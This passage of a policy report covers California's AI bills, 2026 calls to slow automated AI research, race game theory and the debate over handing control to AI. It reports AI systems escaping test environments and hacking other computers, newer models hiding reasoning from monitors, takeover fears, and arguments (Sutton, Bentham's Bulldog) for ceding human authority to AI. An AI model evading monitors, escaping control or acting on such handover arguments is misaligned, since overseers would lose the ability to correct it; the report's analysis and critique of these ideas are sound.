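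Bengio and Li both expected the bill to make it harder to publish some very capable models. Li saw this as a loss to science and competition, while Bengio considered it an acceptable drawback when a release could do serious harm. More facts about the bill would not have settled their disagreement, because it depended on how much risk someone is willing to accept for the benefits of openness.

It is unclear how far companies would have held back their models. The bill was vetoed, so nothing was published under it to compare with what they had published before.

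### Who would enforce the rules

Bengio wrote in his reply to Li that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework." Yet he also praised the bill for relying on developers to assess their own risks, and his joint letter with Hinton and Russell pointed out that companies would not need a licence or permission from a government agency before releasing a model. These positions are consistent only if somebody checks the companies' work. Under the bill, auditors, the attorney general and employees willing to report problems would have done this.

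The arrangement required less trust in government than a licensing system would have, because officials would usually act after a developer had made its own decision. People could still disagree about whether those officials were competent. The opinion article in TIME argued that the bill did not reflect an understanding of how AI development works. A critic who believes this would consider a vague standard such as "reasonable care" dangerous, because the people applying it may not know what is reasonable. A supporter might prefer the same standard because it can change with the technology, while a detailed list of tests would soon be out of date.

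People also disagreed about whether the state or the federal government should act. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle risks such as the spread of biological weapons, because they were a matter of national security. Bengio said that he, like Li, would prefer federal rules, but that Congress was gridlocked and California could act. Newsom partly agreed with Bengio. He wrote that a law for California alone might well be warranted, that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. But he rejected this bill because he thought it did not rest on enough evidence about what AI systems could do.

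Both sides had connections that may be relevant. Wiener's office helped arrange Bengio's article. Li had founded World Labs, an AI company that had raised $230 million, according to Fortune's report on the veto. The bill would have applied to her company only if it had trained or modified a model expensive enough to pass the thresholds. Neither connection makes the arguments wrong, and readers can check them against the bill's public text.

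Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who had supported SB 1047, later backed a different way of enforcing safety rules. Under SB 813, a California proposal from 2025, developers could gain some protection in court by having independent private bodies certify their safety practices. In an open letter, Hinton, Bengio and colleagues called it the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". They were willing to let private organisations do much of a regulator's usual work, as long as those organisations were independent of the developer.

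### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers to propose principles for future legislation and chose Li as one of the group's leaders. Wiener said in a California Senate press release that the debate had already forced the major AI companies to be specific about the protections they could offer.

The group's final report, from June 2025, recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections, outside assessments and a system for reporting incidents. It did not endorse any bill. Wiener used its recommendations to revise SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

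| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the strictest duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Developers must write, follow and publish one | Large developers must write, follow and publish one |
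| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | Developers may not use or release them | No general prohibition |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to carry one out | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
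| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept most of the disclosure requirements but dropped most of the limits on what a company could do. A large developer that finds a serious risk in its own model has to describe its assessment, but the law does not forbid it to release the model. The maximum penalty would also be small for a company that spends billions on computing.

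Famous researchers did not exchange open letters over SB 53 as they had over SB 1047. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified support, endorsed SB 53 before the governor signed it. Li, who had been the best-known academic opponent of SB 1047, co-led the group whose work shaped SB 53. This suggests that many of the objections in 2024 were to liability, shutdown requirements and the power to block a release, and that researchers find it easier to accept a duty to publish safety plans.

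Silence about the law is weak evidence that opponents changed their minds. Some may have kept quiet because it required too little to be worth opposing. Ng was still wary of state rules in July 2025, when he wrote that he was disappointed Congress had dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, arguing that regulators needed time to learn which risks were realistic.

Hinton and Bengio supported a similar bill in New York, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

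## Automated AI research and the calls of 2026 to slow down

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of improving AI. It becomes recursive self-improvement when each system builds a better successor. In a 2025 interview study, 20 of 25 researchers named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to limit its speed by agreement. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a slower pace. Researchers still disagreed about how much to slow down, who should enforce the limit, and whether any company should slow down alone.

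### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes 25 interviews with researchers about automated AI research, held in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each.

They invited 182 people, and about 14% took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers using terms such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Seven worked for frontier AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The paper calls the participants leading researchers, though five of the nine academics were doctoral students.

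Working alone, Field identified the themes in the transcripts, and an AI model, Claude, classified each participant's position on the main questions. The team did not measure whether a second person would have classified the answers the same way. Many participants were included because they had published on the subject, so the result of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to the whole field. The interviews are more useful for understanding the reasons participants gave.

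The most common reason, given in 18 transcripts, was that automated research would speed up every other danger. If AI can do a decade of research in a year, models that can help design a virus or break into a bank will arrive sooner. In 17 transcripts, participants feared that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it. The first reason may explain why so many agreed. The risk specialists surveyed in late 2025 named two dozen different top concerns, and someone worried about any of them has a reason to worry about automated research too.

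They agreed much less about when it would happen. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path from coding assistants to systems that do research alone. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth, often because computing power or data might run short. Fifteen participants distinguished running experiments from coming up with good ideas, and they often expected the ideas to be harder.

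Participants had several explanations for the split between companies and universities. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. An academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies depend on investors and have a motive to exaggerate. People who expect fast progress may also be more likely to join a company, in which case some of the difference existed before they saw any inside evidence.

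Events have since moved towards the company researchers' view. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that by the second quarter of 2026 a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and AI wrote 80% of the company's code. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" in September. Two days later the company revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. One doctoral student in the study had doubted that language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, but that doubt is now hard to maintain, at least for mathematics. It is still unclear whether AI can keep improving itself without running short of computing power.

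Of the 20 interview participants who gave a clear answer about deployment, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Releasing such a model would help competitors, and the company might gain more from using its computing power for research than for serving customers. A former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. A researcher at a nonprofit saw internal use as a big risk factor because outsiders would have less information.

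### Red lines and transparency

A group of Chinese and Western scientists had already proposed that AI systems must not be able to improve or copy themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". They made the proposal in a statement issued in Beijing in March 2024 by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between them.

The exception for human approval makes the rule less strict than it first appears. A company could let AI do almost all the work of building a new model while an engineer approved each step. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, warns that people may stop understanding such a process but let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail, who may rarely dare to overrule software that has labelled the defendant "high-risk". The word "assistance" means more than a signature,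 but it does not specify how much of the work people must do.

Field and colleagues asked their participants about red lines for automated research. They defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments, which is looser than an outright ban. Participants were divided, and even supporters saw three difficulties:

- **Defining the line.** A precise threshold, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the real danger, while a phrase like "autonomous self-improvement" is hard to test.
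- **Checking compliance.** One company researcher called verification "a nightmare". Some participants thought enforcement would take authoritarian levels of surveillance.
- **Timing.** A line drawn too early could block useful work, and one drawn too late would achieve nothing.

A former company researcher described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule forbids some harmless things, but everyone can see whether somebody has broken it.

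According to the paper's abstract, almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency, but the detailed results identify only five who clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked about it. They wanted companies to report their progress in automating research and to let outsiders see how they use models internally. Transparency alone doesn't slow research down, and if the reports showed that a company was losing control of its models, somebody would still need the means to act.

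### What "Pacing the Frontier" requests

Company employees asked for those means in *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had 1,134 signatories when it appeared and that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The number of signatories later grew to 1,386. They include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

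They warn that AI could soon advance faster than people can understand or control it, and that society "may need the option to buy time". But each company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support international work on the technical methods and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier".

The signatories request tools that would make a slowdown possible, but do not specify them. Unlike the signatories of the March 2023 pause letter, they do not ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts think the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone at once. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they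 don't want a pause".

The signatories expressed a wider range of opinion in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help show that people knew coordination might be necessary, and wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for it before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought that pacing would work only if it was international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

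Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, wrote that if AI will change as much as electricity did, "we better be intentional about how it is introduced to the world". In her view, a "mindless race" without assurances about governance, safety or the public interest prevents AI from being introduced intentionally. She uses "intentional" in the stronger sense, which also requires that a company be free to hold a model back.

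Nobody has published how many employees could have signed, so the share who did is unknown. The signatures are still useful evidence, because company staff were a minority in the main surveys of researchers and the signatories include many of the people who decide what the companies build.

### The warnings of September 2026

During the summer, AI systems had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computers, which made the risk of losing control seem less theoretical. In early September, several senior researchers went further than the July statement.

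OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September that he strongly expected progress to continue into recursive self-improvement. He thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

OpenAI's models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the company tries not to reward or punish what that reasoning says. Training therefore gives a model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan, so people can monitor the text for one. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Newer models can do more without writing anything down, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and their reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AI systems, which the company does have to supervise.

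Two days later Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

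On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He had concluded that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) quotes his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees. He also wanted democratic countries to agree on safety standards and then coordinate with authoritarian governments.

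Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised similar access, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

President Trump rejected an AI slowdown on 13 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen. He said guardrails were possible, but according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, he then said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes Trump's refusal mainly to competition with China and expects no major safety law from a divided Congress before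 a serious incident.

Some critics accepted that the danger was real but distrusted the people asking for restraint. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, especially as Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei's plan would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

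These objections concern who would control the slowdown, and a law could address some of them. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a government power to block unsafe ones. That would take the decision away from the companies, though large companies could still pay for the tests more easily than small ones. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic had done voluntarily.

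### How much slower

The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", had proposed a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* describes the group's July 2026 plan to put off superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", and companies in several countries would scale up slowly. The plan would spread power over more companies and countries. Companies would disclose everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their work.

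Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, had given an even chance of strong AGI by 2030, so by his forecast the plan would hold back AI for years. His co-author Thomas Larsen wanted the final stage to take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Both knew governments might not listen, but Kokotajlo still thought it was worth recommending what would be good.

| Proposal, 2026 | Effect on speed | Who would make it happen |
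|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July) | None yet, but a slowdown would become possible | An international effort with US support |
| AI Futures Project (July) | No superintelligence before 2040 | The US, China and other major powers |
| Pachocki (September) | No faster than confidence in safety allows | Companies at first, then auditors, governments or international bodies |
| Amodei (September) | Slower gains, though progress "will still seem fast" | Companies and democratic governments, then authoritarian governments too |

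Someone could support the first proposal and oppose the other three. More than half of the researchers in the late-2026 survey discussed earlier favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but that result doesn't show which of these plans they would accept.

It is also unclear what would have to happen before companies could speed up again. At a meeting organised by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person dropped out because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions, including fixing weaknesses in computer security, gaining a deep understanding of alignment, and making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

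Conitzer thinks the conditions differed so much because people had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a stronger version of current AI, which hacks and proves theorems but mostly stays inside computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in ways people can follow. A third possibility is AI that thinks so far beyond us that it couldn't usefully ask us what we want, much as an owner can't ask a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Better computer security would help a lot in the first case but hardly at all in the third. Everyone in the group was sceptical about going ahead, but they didn't agree on what "safe" would require.

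### Arguments against slowing down

Some of the best arguments for continuing come from people who also want to slow down. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument is defence, because companies need powerful, aligned models to secure important computer systems, stop rogue agents as they act, and invent new kinds of protection. If attackers will soon have better tools, defenders who wait could be worse off.

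This is a good reason to get the best existing models to defenders quickly, but a weaker reason to train their successors at full speed, because the same training creates the abilities that defenders must guard against. Pachocki himself warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness.

Pachocki also points out that advances in safety have often depended on advances in capability. Researchers could not monitor models' written reasoning until models could reason in writing. A slowdown might therefore delay the next safety method, which is close to the older argument that a pause would leave alignment researchers without evidence. But current models already give researchers plenty to study, and further progress in capability is now undermining the method in Pachocki's own example by making written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Pachocki concludes that companies should both steer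 the research towards safety and slow down where they need to.

Another argument against slowing down is that other countries would not stop. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in democratic countries slowed down, and he saw no way to convince them otherwise or to enforce a deal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same point in September, saying, "We can't pause."

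Amodei's later proposals do not show that he was wrong about enforcement. If only democratic countries slowed down, they could still lose their lead, which may be one reason Anthropic also wants to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. The AI Futures Project proposes verification, so that neither side has to trust the other. That could be very difficult, and an expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought it might be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties. Still, how hard a treaty would be depends on how much verification it needs, and the tools requested in July are meant to make verification easier.

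Other researchers doubt that a limit would be worthwhile. One company researcher in Field and colleagues' study expected that AI might pass a threshold such as automating AI research and that this would be "not that big of a deal". A fixed limit would then have blocked useful progress without any benefit. Another company researcher expected change to be gradual, with no single day when self-improvement begins. If so, governments should have time to react, but only if they can see what is happening and have a response ready. Even people who expect gradual change therefore have some reason to want the tools for both.

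Slowing AI research could delay medical cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If it can, a slowdown would mean that some people die who could have been cured. Amodei accepts this and still favours slowing down, because he thinks building the technology too fast is reckless.

Finally, the danger may be smaller than people feared. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes two researchers who became more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough to keep AI under human control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

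Such optimism makes a slowdown less urgent, but it doesn't mean that either man opposes one. Transformer argues that some of the biggest alignment problems are far from solved. And a 5% risk of extinction is still large. Someone with that estimate might accept a short delay to halve the risk, but refuse a delay of 14 years.

### Why companies might race even if they all want to slow down

Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each can slow down or race. The first number in each cell shows how good the result is for A, and the second how good it is for B. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

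| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies like it best when both slow down. But a company that slows down alone gets 0, because it loses its customers and influence while the danger remains. So if A expects B to race, A should race too.

How sure does A have to be? Write *p* for the probability that B slows down. If A slows down, it can expect 4*p*. If it races, it can expect 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals *p* + 2. Slowing down is better only when

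4*p* > *p* + 2, or *p* > 2/3.

If A is 60% sure that B will slow down, it expects 2.4 from slowing down and 2.6 from racing, so it races. B may reason the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Inspections could fix it by making each company more confident that the other will slow down. A public statement like the one Schulman signed could do the same if rivals believe it.

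The problem becomes harder if a company that races while the other slows down gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because it captures the whole market. Each company then does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would still prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Confidence that the rival will slow down no longer helps, because a company can gain by racing when its rival slows down. Verification tools might be enough to support an agreement in a Stag Hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma somebody also has to punish cheating, and in this example the penalty must reduce the cheat's payoff by more than 1.

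Conitzer shows that the kind of game the players face depends on how dangerous self-improvement is. In his model, each player can start a recursive self-improvement project. Whoever starts one gains 1, and each project does expected damage *r* to both players. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*. If only one starts, that player gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If neither starts, both get 0.

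With *r* = 3/4, a player who starts alone gets 1/4, which is better than nothing. If the other player has started, joining in gives −1/2 and holding back gives −3/4. So both start, and each loses 1/2.

Conitzer also considers a case in which a second project adds no danger, because self-improvement is either certain to end in disaster or always harmless, and nobody knows which. If both projects start, each then gets 1 − *r*. The table gives the results for the whole range of *r*.

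| Expected damage | If the damage adds up | If a second project adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| *r* below 1/2 | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
| *r* between 1/2 and 1 | Both start and both lose (Prisoner's Dilemma) | Both start and both gain |
| *r* above 1 | Neither starts, whatever the other does | Each starts only if the other does (Stag Hunt) |

The bottom row matters most for people who think the danger is very high. If each project adds to the damage, a company that believed *r* was above 1 would need no treaty to make it stop, since its own project would hurt it more than it helped. The argument that "they will do it anyway, so we might as well" makes sense only if a second project adds little or no danger.

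Conitzer compares that case to two neighbours who both like candles and live in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles and the house burns down, the other loses everything too, so he might as well enjoy candles of his own. Yet neither would light any if he lived there alone, and the obvious starting point is that nobody does. Conitzer suggests they could have got into the habit when only tiny, harmless candles were available, just as companies got used to racing when their models were less dangerous. He thinks the companies should be able to coordinate on the safer choice now that the danger is different.

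Conitzer's model leaves out one of the main motives for racing. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, reports Coxon's claim that Anthropic was racing to be first because it believed it was the only responsible company. Suppose Anthropic thought its own project would do damage of 0.3 and a rival's would do 0.9. In the version of the model where damages add up, starting its own project would raise the total from 0.9 to 1.2. Racing makes the world safer only if finishing first lets the careful company stop the rival or protect everyone from the rival's system. A company that makes this argument should be able to explain how it would do that.

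Real companies also have more choices than starting or holding back. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns, and it released the model on 3 September. So a company can slow down alone for a few weeks, though it may not be able to do so for a year.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, once committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

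Anthropic dropped the promise because it feared slowing down alone, the 0 in the first table. That is a sound reason if rivals would have carried on and the company would have lost its influence by pausing. But unconditional promises also affect what rivals expect. In the example above, slowing down makes sense for each company only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will too, and a competitor has less reason to be sure of a company that has just withdrawn its commitment. Amodei's call in September did not restore that commitment. His one unconditional promise was to let in outside evaluators, which would help rivals check whether Anthropic was keeping to an agreement once there was one.

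## Whether people should stay in control of AI for good

Researchers who argue over audits, open models or a slower pace mostly assume that people should end up in control of AI. A few prominent people reject that goal. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, thinks that AI will eventually succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. Others want people to hand most important decisions to AI once it has proved trustworthy. In November 2026 Axios reported that some Anthropic employees held a view like this, and the company's chief executive denied holding it himself.

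Calls for human control often combine three questions:

- Can people control AI that is far more capable than they are?
- Should people keep control while such AI is new and poorly understood?
- Should people keep control forever?

Someone may want people to keep tight control of AI for the next thirty years and still hope that this control eventually becomes unnecessary.

### The dispute of November 2026

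Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills attributed this to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and did not say how many employees agreed.

Supporters of this view often start with self-driving cars. They argue that if statistics show that AI drives more safely than people, people should drive less. By the same reasoning, if AI could prevent disasters better than anyone else, it would be wrong not to let it.

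Leaders at other companies had already objected publicly, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Dario Amodei replied the day the Axios report appeared. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, arguing that even if a ruler could decide faster than a parliament, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

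Some of Amodei's earlier remarks are harder to interpret. In February 2026 he told The New York Times that people will want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

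In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and cites more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Most of the remarks fit the denial, since they concern particular tasks. The economy in the 2024 essay fits less well, because a system that distributes a country's resources does much of what a government does. But Amodei presented it as a possibility, not a plan.

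Mills also cited an Anthropic slide that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces it to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it went through full corporate approval, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe now. He also reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, has publicly rejected the idea of a handover.

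### Governing society and completing a task

Amodei's main defence was that Axios had confused letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it complete a task from beginning to end. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he called his view of letting AI complete whole tasks "mixed". His examples were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thinks such automation is often clearly desirable, but that companies may need to slow or stop some uses to limit job losses.

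The distinction is clear for a cancer drug, but less clear for public administration. Suppose a welfare agency lets AI decide disability claims. Each claim is a task with a beginning and an end. But if the AI decides every claim and officials almost never overrule it, its judgement becomes the agency's policy. Legislators could still change the rules, but only if they understood how the AI was applying them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. If he is right, people could lose control without anyone having decided to give it up.

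Money could have a similar effect. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to workers, and those companies would have more to spend on lobbying.

Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, sided with him. The accusation has some force, because OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are all building systems that do more work alone. Naming a task that it will not fully automate is better evidence of a company's commitment to human control than repeating a slogan. Amodei came close to naming one when he said that AI may need limits on how autonomously it builds the next AI systems. But The Straits Times reports that Claude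 was already writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, so it is unclear where that limit would be.

### The case for handing over

Dean Ball of OpenAI says there is a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that AI will take over the running of companies and governments. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people in the industry expect this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball "despises" the idea. He argues that if its adherents had known in advance what today's AI can do, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is now. He admits he could be wrong, especially if companies run entirely by AI begin to outperform those run by people.

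Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who fits Ball's account. He told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. He thought it much better than everyone dying.

Others think a handover would be good. Teslo reads Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", as favouring it if people were sure that a godlike AI was fully aligned. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) while a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. It makes a detailed case for a handover, arguing that AI could become more virtuous than people, better at difficult decisions, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change.

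The argument also depends on Bentham's Bulldog's guesses about the long-term future. In the best case, AI works out the correct moral theory and acts on it. A future guided by a compromise among reasonable moral views would be worth less than 10% as much, and a future with no such guidance would be worth less than 10% of that. Bentham's Bulldog expects a future with no such guidance if people stay in charge, so keeping human control would lose more than 99% of the possible value. Someone who thought ordinary politics could achieve half of the possible value would have much less reason to risk giving up control.

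Even this proposal requires human control during the transition. Before a handover, Bentham's Bulldog says people should have strong evidence that the AI is not hiding its motives. The AI should also have stable preferences, be good at moral reasoning and have succeeded at something less important, such as running a company. People should also spend a period making major decisions in consultation with AI.

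Bentham's Bulldog compares a handover to representative democracy, in which voters already let others decide for them. But voters can remove their representatives at the next election. The proposal requires the AI to remain willing to change its values, but this would not guarantee that people could take power back if they changed their minds.

### Sutton's argument for succession

Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why succession is inevitable:

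1. No single authority represents humanity and can decide how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The successors could be AI systems or people whose abilities AI has enhanced.

He has other reasons for welcoming this. In the February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) described AI as the next big step in the development of the universe, which people should embrace with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He also argues that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*

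Sutton also distrusts whoever would control AI. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he thinks many calls for safety "are really calls for centralised control", and that central authorities may abuse their power. The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of 'centralized control of AI'* lists pauses, safety requirements and limits on computing power among his examples of such calls. He prefers decentralised cooperation, in which people and machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. His objection to centralised power would also count against Alexander's version of a handover, in which one AI would arrange the whole world.

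There are several possible replies:

- **Governments can agree on limits without a world government.** They did so for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Superintelligence would be harder, because companies had substitutes for those chemicals and nothing obvious could replace superintelligence.
- **Intelligence does not automatically bring power.** The cleverest people do not run most countries. This comparison may fail for AI that is much further ahead of us than any person is ahead of another.
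- **Something can be inevitable and still bad.** People who expect to lose control eventually may still have good reason to delay it and to influence what comes afterwards.
- **The slavery argument applies only if AI has interests of its own.** Most of the conference authors surveyed in May 2024 doubted that any AI system had subjective experience yet. Even if such systems become possible, people could avoid enslaving them by not building them.
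- **Cooperation requires each side to have something to offer.** If AI could do everything better and more cheaply, people might have little to bargain with.

Before Sutton, the roboticist Hans Moravec expressed a similar view in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Other computer scientists want people to stay in charge. Mowshowitz reports that Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Harvard hopes to use monitoring and aligned AI systems to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. But Barak thinks people will lose control on the current path. He thinks preventing this requires a limit on the rate of progress, but he does not know how to set or enforce one.

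### The case against fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell, who criticised the AI Impacts survey for leaving out ethics conferences, wants people to keep control of much less powerful systems too. In February 2025 she and three colleagues at Hugging Face published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running programs or sending emails, without instructions for every step. The paper ranks systems by how much the model decides:

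| Type of system | What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It summarises an email |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths to take | It sends a complaint to one department or another |
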